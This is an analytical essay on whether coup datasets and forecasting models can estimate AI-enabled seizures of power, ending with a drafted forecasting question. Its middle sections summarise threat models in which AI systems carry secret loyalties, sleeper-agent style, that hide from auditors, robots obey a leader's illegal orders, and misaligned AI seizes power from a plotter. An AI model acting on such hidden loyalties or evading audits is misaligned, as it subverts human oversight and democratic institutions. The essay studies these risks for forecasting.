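# Can historical coup data forecast AI-enabled seizures of power?

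## Coups, coup forecasts and what AI might change

A coup is an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the sitting chief executive. Political scientists have catalogued several hundred coups since the Second World War, and some use the catalogues to estimate which countries are likely to have one next. More recently, researchers who study advanced AI have argued that it could allow one person or a very small group to seize state power, even in rich, stable democracies, where coups have hardly ever happened.

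An AI-enabled seizure of power is an illegitimate takeover of a state by one person or a small group that would have failed, or that nobody would have tried, without advanced AI. There are no past cases, so anyone estimating the probability of such a takeover will probably use coup data, the best available record of insiders trying to seize a state. Whether that is sensible depends a good deal on what the data contain and what forecasters have been able to do with them.

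### What counts as a coup

The definition of a coup given above follows the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a working paper on how leaders lose office, describes their definition as the one most scholars use. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) compared how 14 earlier studies had identified coups, then set rules for which targets, perpetrators and tactics qualify an event as a coup.

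To count as a coup, an attempt must target the chief executive. When Nepalese police revolted against their officers over bad food rations, that was a mutiny, because nobody challenged the prime minister. The perpetrators must come from inside the state, though they need not be soldiers. Foreign powers may help but may not lead. Iran in 1953 counts because Iranians carried out the overthrow with CIA support, but the fall of Idi Amin in 1979 does not, because the Tanzanian army drove him out. Powell and Thyne included civilians because a definition limited to soldiers would have biased the data towards successes. Civilian politicians often start an attempt on their own, and the army decides later whether it succeeds. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried in 1962 and failed for lack of military support, and the narrower definition would have excluded his attempt.

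The attempt must be illegal, but it need not be violent, and most are bloodless. It must also be overt, which means someone visibly tried to take power. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours because the press misses many of them and governments invent others to justify repression. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 Soviet coup, which sidelined Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne concede that the seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

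A self-coup, also called an executive coup or *autogolpe*, is an illegal act by which a sitting leader removes the checks on their own power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a 2026 guide for US officials, classes Tunisia in 2021 as a successful self-coup and Peru in 2022 as a failed one. It also applies the term to leaders who refuse to concede a lost election. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups because the leader is the perpetrator, not the target, and they removed 52 such events from their candidate list. That is a large omission for studying AI-enabled seizures of power, since a head of state with loyal AI systems is among those most often named as possible perpetrators.

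A consolidated democracy is one so settled that its estimated risk of breakdown is close to zero. The estimate is based on how such countries have behaved so far, so calling a country consolidated describes its history but also assumes that whatever protected it will continue to do so.

### Three datasets and their counts

Powell and Thyne merged the lists in the 14 earlier studies and matched up duplicate records, which left 1,259 alleged coups. They checked these against newspaper archives and other historical sources and kept 450. The rejected events included 171 for which they found no evidence, 167 in which nobody had openly moved against the leader, and 153 that were rebel or insurgent fighting. Their own search added seven, bringing the total to 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Africa had 169 of the attempts, the Americas 145 and Europe 12.

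Powell and Thyne have kept updating the list since, and in 2026 they provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August and announced that substantial revisions would follow. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 245 coup-related removals of leaders in their data from 1950 to 2024, and the Council on Foreign Relations counts more than 490 failed and successful coups since 1950.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, is much broader than Powell and Thyne's dataset. Version 2.2.2 lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies, which Powell and Thyne leave out. It also has a category for self-coups, which it calls "auto-coups", and allows for rebels among the initiators. For one recent version, the Cline Center reviewed the events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and added 66 of them. Its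 coders classify an event in the United States on 6 January 2021, the day of the attack on the Capitol, as both a dissident coup and an auto-coup. They have also reclassified an event in Brazil in December 2022 from attempted coup to conspiracy.

Chin, Carter and Wright built the third dataset, Colpus, to record who the coup-makers were and what they wanted. In *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (2021), they observed that no existing global dataset captured this. Colpus also differs in coverage from the Cline Center's dataset. After comparing the two lists, the Cline Center added 47 events from Colpus to its own.

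These differences affect any forecast that an analyst builds on a base rate, which is how often an event has happened per unit of exposure, for example coups per country per year. The Cline Center records 880 realized and attempted coups, while the Council's figure is a little over 490. The Cline Center's data begin five years earlier, but those extra years are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Using the Cline Center's data instead of the Council's could therefore nearly double the base rate, and counting conspiracies could raise it further.

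### How forecasters make and score a coup forecast

The raw material of a coup model is a table in which each row is a country-year, that is, one country observed for one year. The outcome column holds a 1 if the country had a coup that year and a 0 if it did not. The row for Niger in 2023 gets a 1, and nearly every other row gets a 0. The remaining columns hold predictors such as the age of the regime or the level of infant mortality. Modellers lag these by a year, pairing the coups of 2018 with the conditions of 2017, so that the model uses only what a forecaster could have known in advance. In symbols, the model is a function

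$$p_{i,t} = f(x_{i,t-1})$$

where $x_{i,t-1}$ stands for the predictors for country $i$ in the year before $t$, and $p_{i,t}$ is the probability of a coup there in year $t$. Fitting the model means choosing $f$ so that its probabilities agree as well as possible with the zeros and ones that followed. The modeller then tries it on later years that played no part in the fitting.

Andreas Beger and Michael Ward's forecasts for 2020, which they published on the site Predictive Heuristics, are a convenient example, though a dated one. They predate most of the recent coups in the Sahel, and economists at the International Monetary Fund have since built their own model. Beger and Ward took their outcomes from the Powell and Thyne list and their predictors from datasets on rulers and elections, on ethnic groups' share of power and on the quality of democracy, along with World Bank figures for infant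 mortality, mobile phones and internet use. They used random forests for $f$. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the rows, and its forecast is the average of the trees' forecasts. Beger and Ward fitted the forests to data from 1960 to 2018, then used the 2019 values to estimate each country's risk for 2020.

They also ran test forecasts for 2010 to 2019, years for which they already knew what had happened. The results were these:

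| Outcome | Country-years with the outcome | Share of all country-years | Area under the ROC curve | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any coup attempt | 18 | 1.2% | 0.810 | 0.047 |
| Successful coup | 10 | 0.7% | 0.781 | 0.043 |
| Failed coup attempt | 9 | 0.6% | 0.800 | 0.021 |

(Ten and nine make nineteen. Presumably one country had a failure and a success in the same year.)

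The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve measures discrimination, which is how well a model ranks risky cases above safe ones. An area of 0.81 means that, given one randomly chosen country-year with a coup attempt and one without, the model assigns the higher risk to the one with the attempt 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. That is a respectable score for an event as erratic as a coup.

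The last column, the area under the precision-recall curve, looks far worse. Precision is the share of alarms that precede a coup attempt, and recall is the share of coup attempts that the alarms catch. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision as an analyst lowers the alarm threshold to catch one attempt after another. Random guessing would score 0.012, the share of country-years with an attempt. Beger and Ward's model scored 0.047, which is about four times better but still means that, on average, only about one alarm in 21 was correct.

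Both scores describe the same forecasts, and the arithmetic that reconciles them is simple. Eighteen attempts at a rate of 1.2% imply about 1,500 country-years in the test. Suppose an analyst picks a threshold that catches two thirds of the attempts and wrongly flags a fifth of the quiet country-years, which is about what an area of 0.81 would allow. The analyst catches 12 attempts and raises nearly 300 false alarms, so about 4% of the alarms are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of country-years with an attempt, $r$ the share of attempts caught and $q$ the share of quiet country-years wrongly flagged, then

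$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + q(1-\pi)}$$

If half of all country-years had a coup attempt, 77% of the alarms would be correct with the same $r$ and $q$, even though the model would be no better at ranking. Coup attempts are so rare that even a modest error rate among country-years without one produces far more false alarms than true ones.

Neither area in the table measures calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a model is well calibrated, about 5% of the country-years to which it assigns a 5% risk should go on to have a coup. A model can rank country-years perfectly and still be very poorly calibrated. If Beger and Ward had divided all their probabilities by ten, the ranking and both areas would have stayed the same, but the probabilities would have been badly wrong. Calibration would also be hard to check with 18 events. Among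 100 country-years with a stated risk of 5%, one expects five attempts, but anything between one and nine would be unsurprising.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply such a model to AI. A diplomatic service deciding which embassies to warn mostly needs a ranking, but someone forecasting an AI-enabled seizure of power needs the probability itself, often for a single country and usually for one near the bottom of the list. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that most scholars regard a history of coups as the structural factor most likely to raise the chance of another. A consolidated democracy typically has no recent coups, so a model that relies on past coups will give it a very low probability. Almost no coups have happened in such countries, so there is little data to check whether that probability is about right or much too low.

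### The argument that AI changes the problem

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI would greatly raise the risk of coups, including in established democracies. They start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, senior officials of the US Justice Department resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Davidson and colleagues see three ways AI could weaken this check.

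One risk is what the report calls singular loyalty. If AI systems replace soldiers and civil servants, whoever sets up the systems could make them obey one leader. This could begin without a conspiracy. In one of the report's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival power buys AI-controlled robots in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. The head of state later gives an illegal order, and some of the robots comply. Because leaders have legitimate authority, it is hard to specify in advance when a machine should stop deferring to them, particularly in a constitutional crisis where the authorities disagree about the law.

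A different danger is secret loyalty, where AI systems appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company. Once AI systems do most of the company's research, the executive could instruct them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after. Compromised systems could eventually end up in the armed forces. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agent" models that conceal a goal until a trigger appears. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the deception in such models was basic and easy to discover, and that detection methods will also improve. But they worry that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or less access to the model and its training data.

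The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful systems. A few organisations develop the most capable AI, a handful of people run each of them, and a government might merge these organisations into a single project. By the report's rough calculation, the largest AI company might have about $10^{23}$ computing operations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second, so if AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-equivalent workers. Davidson and colleagues favour the upper end of that range. A person with sole control of this workforce could use it to plan strategy, break into military networks or design weapons. They could even build an armed force in secret, which has never been practical because it took thousands of people who might talk.

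Exclusive access also makes both kinds of loyalty easier to arrange, since the systems can advise a leader on which deployments to push for and help hide a loyalty from inspectors. It could also help someone seize power in more familiar ways. The report describes a president who wins landslides with AI-designed campaigns, prosecutes opponents selectively and then dissolves the legislature. It also describes officers who hack the AI adviser that most of the military consults, so that it tells everyone at once that a coup has already succeeded. In both scenarios, whoever seizes power still has to win over or mislead other people, and past coups and self-coups look more relevant to these scenarios than to a takeover by robots.

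These arguments concern AI well beyond what existed when the report appeared in April 2025. Davidson and colleagues assume systems that surpass the best human experts in the skills that matter for taking power, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Singular and secret loyalties become dangerous only once governments and armed forces have deployed such systems widely, although a secret military build-out would not require wide deployment. Their evidence is mostly reasoning about incentives and capabilities, illustrated with invented scenarios. They call the risk "alarmingly high" but give no probability, and they decline to say how many people in a position to seize power would want to. If their argument is right, an obstacle to seizing power could disappear, but a forecaster would still have to estimate how often anyone would then act.

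Some coups have involved very few soldiers. Davidson and colleagues cite 150 in Gabon in the 1960s, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and only 10 in Ghana in 1981. But those soldiers succeeded because the rest of the army let them. Other units stayed out of it because they feared bloodshed, sympathised with the plotters, did not know what was going on until too late, or simply did nothing. The political scientist Naunihal Singh's account of coups centres on how soldiers guess what other soldiers will do. Every coup in the datasets depended in this way on the cooperation of many people, even if most of them only stayed in barracks. It is unclear what those coups can teach us about a seizure of power that does not need such cooperation.

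## Defining the event to be forecast

How useful past coups are for forecasting depends partly on which event is being forecast. A general who uses AI to outwit rival units is attempting something officers have attempted hundreds of times, but the coup datasets contain no case like the head of an AI company taking over a government through hidden loyalties in its software. Both would be AI-enabled seizures of power, so a forecaster has to choose between them before choosing a reference class, the set of past cases from which to take a base rate.

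### Who acts

Officers are the easiest case to match with historical data. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023), in *Coup leaders*, identified the leaders of 474 coups between 1950 and 2020 and found that soldiers led most of them. They also separated junior, mid-ranking and senior officers, so an analyst worried about the general in charge of a country's autonomous weapons can look at senior officers alone. Those officers are a good match for such a general in motive and position but a poor one in method, because they depended on other soldiers.

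For a head of government, the closest reference class is the self-coup, but it has fewer recorded cases than the military coup, and scholars disagree about which events count. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) draws on eight datasets and some original research to list 147 self-coups from 1950 to 2022, plus 90 candidates that did not fully meet its criteria. Including all the candidates would raise the base rate by 61%. Goldsmith also distinguishes self-coups, which are rapid, from takeovers in which a leader gathers power through small, quasi-legal steps. A president with loyal AI systems could use either method, and a gradual takeover might have no obvious date to record in country-year data. Self-coups are still a better guide to such a president than military coups are, because the leader starts with legal authority that soldiers, officials and perhaps AI systems already obey.

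A takeover by a company has no close precedent. Powell and Thyne count only attempts by people inside the state, so their data would exclude an attempt by a company executive. The nearest events are probably 18 that they rejected because foreign governments or mercenaries were responsible, and mercenaries are also people who can refuse to take part or reveal the plot. An executive might become an insider, though. In a hypothetical scenario from Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the US government puts all AI development under a council of officials and executives, and one company secures three of the nine seats. Someone in one of those seats would arguably be part of the state, so an illegal move by them against the president could count as a coup. Even then, the few civilian-led coups on record would be a very loose guide.

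### Attempts, countries and dates

Counting only successful coups instead of all attempts roughly halves the historical rate, but that ratio may not hold for AI-enabled seizures of power. Someone who needs few accomplices might wait until success is nearly certain. Failed attempts might also be harder to recognise. In October 2000 the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and Powell and Thyne left the case out because they considered it only a plot. A hidden loyalty that auditors found in a military AI system before anyone used it would be a similar case. Success is easier to judge, so it makes a better forecasting question, although it leaves out near misses that a forecaster would badly want to know about.

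The number of countries and the length of the window can change the answer far more. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk is one in 10,000 per year in each of 30 rich democracies. The chance in one named country in one year is then 0.01%. The chance of at least one seizure among the 30 within ten years is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{30\times 10}\approx 0.03$$

or about 3%. Two people could quote figures 300 times apart and agree completely. The formula assumes that the risk is constant and that countries are independent, and neither is likely here. A hidden loyalty in a widely sold system could expose many countries at once, and the risk will presumably grow as governments hand more work to AI.

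### How much AI must contribute

A seizure of power counts as AI-enabled only if it depended on AI. This excludes trivial uses, such as drafting the broadcast that announces the new government, because almost any plotter can now use AI in that way. Nobody can rerun a takeover without AI to test whether it depended on it, so a judge needs evidence of what actually happened.

The most useful evidence that AI enabled a seizure of power is probably that it replaced people whose help the plotters would otherwise have needed. Examples include machines carrying out an order that soldiers refused, AI systems running the ministries after officials walked out, and AI doing the work of a team of hackers too large to recruit in secret. Using AI to draft the plotters' broadcast doesn't qualify, because they could easily have written it themselves.

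Cases where AI replaces only some of a plot's accomplices are harder to judge. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, argues that such models considerably reduce the number of people needed to cause targeted political disruption. If AI cuts the number of accomplices a plot needs from 200 to 40, the takeover counts as AI-enabled only when the plotters could not have found the other 160. A judge would have to infer that from failed recruitment, abandoned earlier plans or testimony. Reasonable judges will sometimes disagree, so the question should state a standard of proof, and "more likely than not" is probably the most workable one.

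A plotter might also lose power to the AI. One reader, replying to Davidson and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, argued that a person attempting an AI-enabled coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use humans to control it. If the AI ends up in charge, a forecaster should record the event as an AI takeover and not as an AI-enabled coup. Otherwise an overall estimate of AI risk could count the same probability twice.

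### Whether to make the forecast conditional

Let $S$ be an AI-enabled seizure of power within the window and $C$ the arrival of some stated AI capability within it. Then

$$P(S) = P(C)\,P(S \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(S \mid \text{not } C)$$

The last term should be small if $C$ is close to the minimum that a seizure needs. If we ignore that term, a forecaster who gives the capability a 20% chance of arriving, and a seizure a 10% chance if it does, gets 2% overall. A forecaster who puts those two probabilities at 80% and 2.5% also gets 2%. The two disagree about how dangerous the technology is, but only their conditional forecasts show it.

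A conditional forecast may never be scored, because its condition may not be met. The forecasting platform Metaculus asked two questions about whether a successful coup would happen in Africa or Latin America by February 2026, one assuming a US attack on Venezuela before 2026 and the other assuming none. Six forecasters gave a 24% chance with an attack and 14% without one. When the attack happened, Metaculus annulled the second question and settled the first as Yes. Forecasts that assume an AI capability will also go unscored if that capability never arrives.

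### Two takeovers that are hard to classify

A forecasting question that uses the word "coup" should define it. Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba used Google search data to study how people in the Americas use the word, in an essay for Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues' *Forum* (2022), a collection prompted by the attack on the US Capitol. Searches for it rose around impeachments and mass protests as well as military interventions. Smith and Borba suggest asking instead whether an event removes a leader or keeps one in power, and how openly it violates the constitution. The first question is difficult to answer for Guinea-Bissau in November 2025, and the second is difficult to answer for Madagascar in October 2025.

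In Guinea-Bissau, President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and his main opponent both claimed to have won the election of 23 November. Three days later, before the official results were released, officers announced on television that they had taken power and suspended the electoral process. According to the Associated Press (2025), Embaló told the media that he was under arrest, then left for Senegal on a chartered flight. One of the generals who led the takeover had been his personal military adviser. Former Nigerian president Goodluck Jonathan, who was there as an election observer, called it a "ceremonial coup" that Embaló had staged to stay in power. Dersso and Shewadeg (2025), in *Coup d'état continues to surge*, agree that Embaló orchestrated it but still count it among eleven coups in Africa since 2020. Salah Ben Hammou, a specialist in military coups, noted on allAfrica that the army had also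 intervened at moments of electoral uncertainty in 2003 and 2012.

The evidence on whether the coup was staged kept changing. By September 2026 Embaló was planning to run in a new election that the general leading the transition was barred from contesting, and a commentator in allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026) compared the general to Dmitri Medvedev holding the presidency for Vladimir Putin. In October the authorities said it was not safe enough for Embaló to return and began purging his allies from the army and government. A Radio France Internationale report on allAfrica calls Embaló's intentions a mystery and notes that he has always denied staging the coup. The purge counts against the theory of a staged coup but doesn't refute it, since the conspirators could have fallen out.

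Powell and Thyne's definition excludes self-coups, so the event would count as a successful coup only if Embaló didn't arrange it. An AI-enabled version could be even harder to classify, because a president could give machines an illegal order and then blame hackers.

Madagascar's president, Andry Rajoelina, lost power, but whether the army took it illegally is disputed. International IDEA's *Madagascar* (2025) traces the takeover to an elite army unit, CAPSAT, which joined young protesters on 11 October. Rajoelina fled. BTI Blog's *Madagascar's Unfinished Revolution* (2025) recounts that on 14 October he tried to dissolve the National Assembly, but its members ignored the decree and voted to remove him. Hours later CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced that the unit was taking charge, and the High Constitutional Court quickly approved.

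Randrianirina cites the court's decision as proof that there was no coup. The African Union disagreed and suspended Madagascar, the Institute for Security Studies reports. The Southern African Development Community did not, because the court had handed him power, according to Polity's *The Madagascar upheaval* (2026). But researchers who compile coup data, writing in Deccan Chronicle's *Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel*, point out that Randrianirina's council had earlier said it was suspending the court's powers. That makes the court's ruling weak evidence that the takeover was legal. The protests don't rule out a coup either, because an army unit also tried to seize power. Powell and Thyne rejected 43 candidate events as popular protests, among them the student protests that led to the South Korean president's resignation in 1960, when nobody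 inside the government tried to seize power.

### How public forecasting questions settle coups

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa* (2024) starts from Powell and Thyne's definition and adds self-coups, including a government's refusal to leave after losing a fair election. A case like Guinea-Bissau would therefore probably have counted, regardless of who arranged it. Popular uprisings do not count, but RAND resolved the question as Yes based on events in Madagascar without explaining why that exclusion did not apply. The dates are also untidy. The title specifies "the next six months", but the question stayed open for more than thirteen months, and the resolution note puts Rajoelina's flight in September.

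Other questions rely on press reports to decide whether a coup succeeded. For Metaculus' *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?*, a majority of 14 named sources must "unambiguously report" a successful coup. They range from Reuters and the BBC to Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media. This spares the judge from interpreting constitutional law, but the "unambiguously" requirement is hard to meet when much of the coverage is about whether the president staged the event. The test would also work poorly for an AI-enabled seizure, since few of those newsrooms could tell within weeks what the AI had contributed.

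On Manifold, where users bet play money, the person who writes a question usually settles it. *Will there be a coup attempt against Donald Trump* leaves edge cases to its creator's "best judgement". Manifold's *How many more coups and/or attempts will there be* (2024) relied on a Wikipedia list, and the count included the rebel overthrow of Syria's government, which Powell and Thyne would have excluded as an insurgency. The forecast then becomes partly one about Wikipedia's policies, as a commenter on *Will the US experience a constitutional crisis* remarked about another question of this type. Manifold's *Will elements of the Trump administration attempt a coup* defines the event more carefully. It uses the Cline Center's definition and lists what would count, such as displacing the authority of Congress or preventing a lawful transfer of power.

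Metaculus' *Will there be a successful coup in Africa or Latin America* (2025) opened on 17 November 2025 and closed a day later, with 97 forecasters giving a 30% chance of a coup before the new year. Metaculus annulled the question on 19 November and gave no reason on its page. The question does not appear to have been half of a conditional pair. One possible reason is that the wording did not clearly exclude Madagascar, where the army had taken over a month earlier, but this is a guess. A week after the annulment, soldiers seized power in Guinea-Bissau, but the 97 forecasters received no score for the question.

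### A question that a judge could settle

"Will there be an AI coup?" leaves all of these choices open. Here is a version for the United States that closes most of them:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, will one person, or a group of at most 100 people, illegally take over the powers of the US presidency, or illegally use those powers to stop Congress, the Supreme Court or a presidential election from functioning? The takeover counts only if they keep control for at least 30 days and if, without AI, it would probably have failed or nobody would have tried it.

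For an event to count, its first illegal act must fall within the forecast window. Judges will decide at the end of 2038, using the evidence public by then. A case can look different as time passes, as Guinea-Bissau's did between one week and ten months, and again by eleven months.

The event counts only if at most 100 people knew the aim and helped. People who obeyed without knowing the aim, or who stayed at home, are not included in the 100. The number is arbitrary. Some past coups used fewer than 100 soldiers, so a small group is not in itself a sign that AI was involved. The limit excludes a president whose whole party joins in, and a forecaster who wants to include that case would need to raise it.

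Judges decide whether power was seized *illegally* by applying the law as it stood before the first illegal act. Later approval by a court or legislature does not change their decision, which avoids the argument over Madagascar.

*Take over the powers* covers officers and company executives, including an executive who rules through a compliant president. *Or use them* covers self-coups. Judges record which part applied, because the reference classes differ, but they could still answer the question if this were uncertain, as with Embaló's role. Neither part covers the other routes to concentrated power that Hadshar describes, in which a company becomes too rich for governments to restrain or most people lose the ability to understand what is happening. A low forecast on this question therefore does not show that those routes are unlikely.

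The event is limited to the United States because several of the leading AI companies are there and a single constitution makes illegality easier to define. Other countries need their own versions of the definition.

The definition requires those who seize power to hold it for at least thirty days, whereas Powell and Thyne require only seven. The longer period excludes a takeover that collapses once engineers regain control of hacked systems, but it makes comparison with past success rates slightly less direct.

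A takeover counts as AI-enabled only if a majority of five judges find that AI did work for which the plotters would otherwise have needed other people's cooperation, and that without AI the takeover would more likely than not have failed or never begun. Judges therefore don't need to agree on what makes an AI system "advanced".

Whoever seized the US government might control American courts and newspapers, so the organisers should protect the five judges by naming them in advance and choosing them from several countries. If fewer than three can serve, the organisers should annul the question and publish the reason. Forecasters may still hesitate to bet on Yes if they doubt they would be paid after a seizure of power.

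To make the question conditional, the organisers would replace the fixed window with the five years after a named independent evaluator first reports that AI matches the best human experts at hacking, strategy and persuasion. They would also need to set a deadline for the report and annul the question if none appears by then.

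## Testing whether coup models survived earlier changes

Coup data can help forecast AI-enabled seizures of power only if the link between a country's circumstances and its risk of a coup stays roughly constant. Coups became much rarer around the end of the Cold War and more common again from 2020. An analyst can test whether the link held through each of these large shifts by fitting a model to data from before the shift and comparing its predictions with what happened afterwards.

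### The fall after the Cold War

*Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov, 2011) compared 167 successful coups from 1960 to 1990 with 43 from 1991 to 2004, counting at most one per country per year. Competitive elections followed within five years in 25% of the earlier cases and 74% of the later ones. Successful coups also became less frequent, falling from about 5.4 a year to 3.1. Greece and Mali show the typical outcome in each period. Greek colonels seized power in 1967 and kept it until a botched intervention in Cyprus brought them down, while Malian officers overthrew a one-party government in 1991 and gave up power through competitive elections.

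In *Coups and Democracy* (2013), the published version of that draft, Marinov and Goemans attribute the elections to pressure from Western aid donors, and think the same pressure helps explain the fall in coups. During the Cold War, Western governments often tolerated friendly juntas. After it ended, the United States and the European Union made aid conditional on elections, and coup leaders could no longer turn to Moscow for money.

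The 2011 draft sets out the reasoning as a choice in two stages. A plotter gets $t_{sq}$ from leaving the government alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. A coup succeeds with probability $\alpha$. The plotter can then call an election, which is worth $t_m$, or try to rule without one, which works with probability $\beta$ and is worth 1. A coup is attractive if

$$\alpha \max(\beta, t_m) > t_{sq}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\alpha$ is 0.5, $t_m$ is 0.5 and $t_{sq}$ is 0.3. If juntas usually survive, so that $\beta$ is 0.8, a coup is worth 0.40, and the plotter attempts one and, if it succeeds, tries to stay in power. If donors push $\beta$ down to 0.4, calling an election becomes the better option after a coup. The coup is then worth only 0.25, less than the 0.3 the plotter gets from the current government, so the plotter does not attempt it. A plotter who gets only 0.2 from the current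 government still attempts a coup, but then holds an election. Outside pressure therefore produces fewer coups and more elections, even if donors cannot stop a coup under way. This illustrates the Lucas critique, the argument that relations estimated from past behaviour fail when a change in the rules leads people to behave differently.

The evidence for the part of this story about elections is fairly good. After 1991, a country that depended heavily on Western aid had about a 30% chance each year of holding a competitive election after a coup, compared with 12% for one that depended on it very little. Before 1991, dependence on aid made no detectable difference. Western aid also fell by an average of 20% after a coup in the later period, but not in the earlier one.

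The evidence that aid pressure reduced the number of coups is weaker. If aid pressure had this effect, countries that relied on aid should have had fewer coups after 1991 than similar countries that didn't rely on it. A regression in the draft shows no such relation, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. Goemans and Marinov also acknowledge that coups were already declining in the 1980s, and that rising incomes and more professional armies probably contributed to the decline.

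Goemans (2014), in *A coup for democracy?*, describes the drop in coups after 1992 as a structural break, meaning a change after which the predictors no longer relate to the outcome as they did in earlier data. The drop alone doesn't establish such a break, because coups could have become rarer simply because countries had become richer or older. An old model with up-to-date inputs would then have predicted the drop.

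Cincotta (2023), in *Population Age Structure and the Vulnerability of States to Coups d’État*, provides a better test by holding one important predictor fixed. Countries with young populations have far more coups, and about 85% of the successful coups between 1970 and 2019 happened where the median age was 25.5 or less. Cincotta fitted one curve to the years 1970 to 1989 and another to 1995 to 2019, leaving out the ambiguous years between. Each gives the probability of a successful coup in a year as

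$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(k+am)}}$$

where $m$ is the country's median age. The fitted values are $k=-1.718$ and $a=-0.067$ for the Cold War, and $k=-1.749$ and $a=-0.113$ for the later period. Putting some ages into the two curves gives these annual probabilities:

| Median age | 1970–1989 | 1995–2019 | Later risk as a share of earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 | 5.3% | 2.4% | 45% |
| 23 | 3.7% | 1.3% | 35% |
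| 30 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 25% |
| 40 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 16% |

In 2005, a country with a median age of 17.5 faced less than half the risk that an equally young country had faced in 1980. Cincotta describes the later probabilities as about half the earlier ones, which fits the youngest countries best. The proportional fall looks larger at older ages, but this may be noise, because the two slopes differ by only about one and a half standard errors. Risk fell at every stage of population ageing, including in older countries, which tend to be richer and depend less on donors. This is some evidence that aid isn't the whole explanation.

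Both curves slope downwards throughout, so they rank countries in the same order. A forecaster's 1989 ranking of countries by median age would still have been useful in 2005, but the forecaster's probabilities would have been more than twice as high as they should have been for the youngest countries, and even further off for the rest.

In their draft, Goemans and Marinov make a similar comparison with more predictors. They estimated which countries had successful coups before 1991, then did the same for 1991 to 2001. Poorer countries and those with more past coups were at higher risk in both periods, and neither relation changed by more than its margin of error. Electoral democracy had almost no association with coup risk before 1991 once the other predictors were accounted for, but afterwards it was associated with about 83% lower odds of a coup. The two estimates are nearly three standard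 errors apart, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A model fitted before 1991 would have ranked poor countries with coup histories about right, but would have overestimated the risk in the democracies among them. The protection that democracy appears to offer in recent data is therefore fairly new, at least among the countries where coups happen. It would be a mistake to treat it as constant when forecasting an AI-enabled seizure of power in a democracy.

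### The wave since 2020

On 17 November 2017, Pew Research Center (2017) listed Thailand's coup of May 2014 as the world's most recent successful coup. The general impression that coups were dying out was reasonable, even though Zimbabwe's army was removing Robert Mugabe that same week. Chin and Kirkpatrick (2023), in *African coups in the COVID-19 era*, found that 2018 was only the second year in over half a century without a coup attempt in Africa. By then, fewer than 2% of African states had experienced an attempt in the previous two years, down from a peak of nearly 30% in the 1960s.

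Between August 2020 and November 2022 there were eleven coup attempts in Africa, and seven succeeded. Mali and Burkina Faso each had two successful coups, and Chad, Guinea and Sudan one each. The share of African states with an attempt in the previous two years rose to 13%. Chin and Kirkpatrick found that the affected countries were disproportionately poor and had recent histories of coups, as one would expect from earlier research. They found little evidence that one coup had directly set off another.

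Successful coups followed in Niger and Gabon in 2023, then in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025, though whether the last two count is disputed. On 7 December 2025, soldiers in Benin announced on television that they had suspended the constitution, but the government regained full control within a day. In allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell count eleven successful military takeovers in Africa from 2020 to the Benin attempt.

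The latest attempt was in Niger on 29 August 2026, against a general who had taken power in a coup three years earlier. Soldiers fought loyal forces across the capital for several hours. allAfrica's *Niger Junta Remains in Control After Attempted Coup* (2026) reports that Russia said its troops helped defeat them. The plotters included frontline soldiers from the south-west, where Islamic State fighters had inflicted some of the army's heaviest losses. Ben Hammou argues in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that juntas which promise security and fail to provide it create plotters among the junior officers who do the fighting.

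If Marinov and Goemans are right about the 1990s, weaker outside pressure should make coups more attractive again, and there are signs of this. Ben Hammou and Powell point to the muted foreign reaction to the takeovers in Zimbabwe and Chad. African Union rules bar coup leaders from standing in elections, but leaders in Chad and Gabon did so with almost no consequences. Juntas also stay in power much longer than they did in the early 2000s. In the earlier model, $\beta$ has gone back up. Public opinion has moved too. In Benin, support for army rule rose from under 11% in a survey round that ended in 2013 to about a third.

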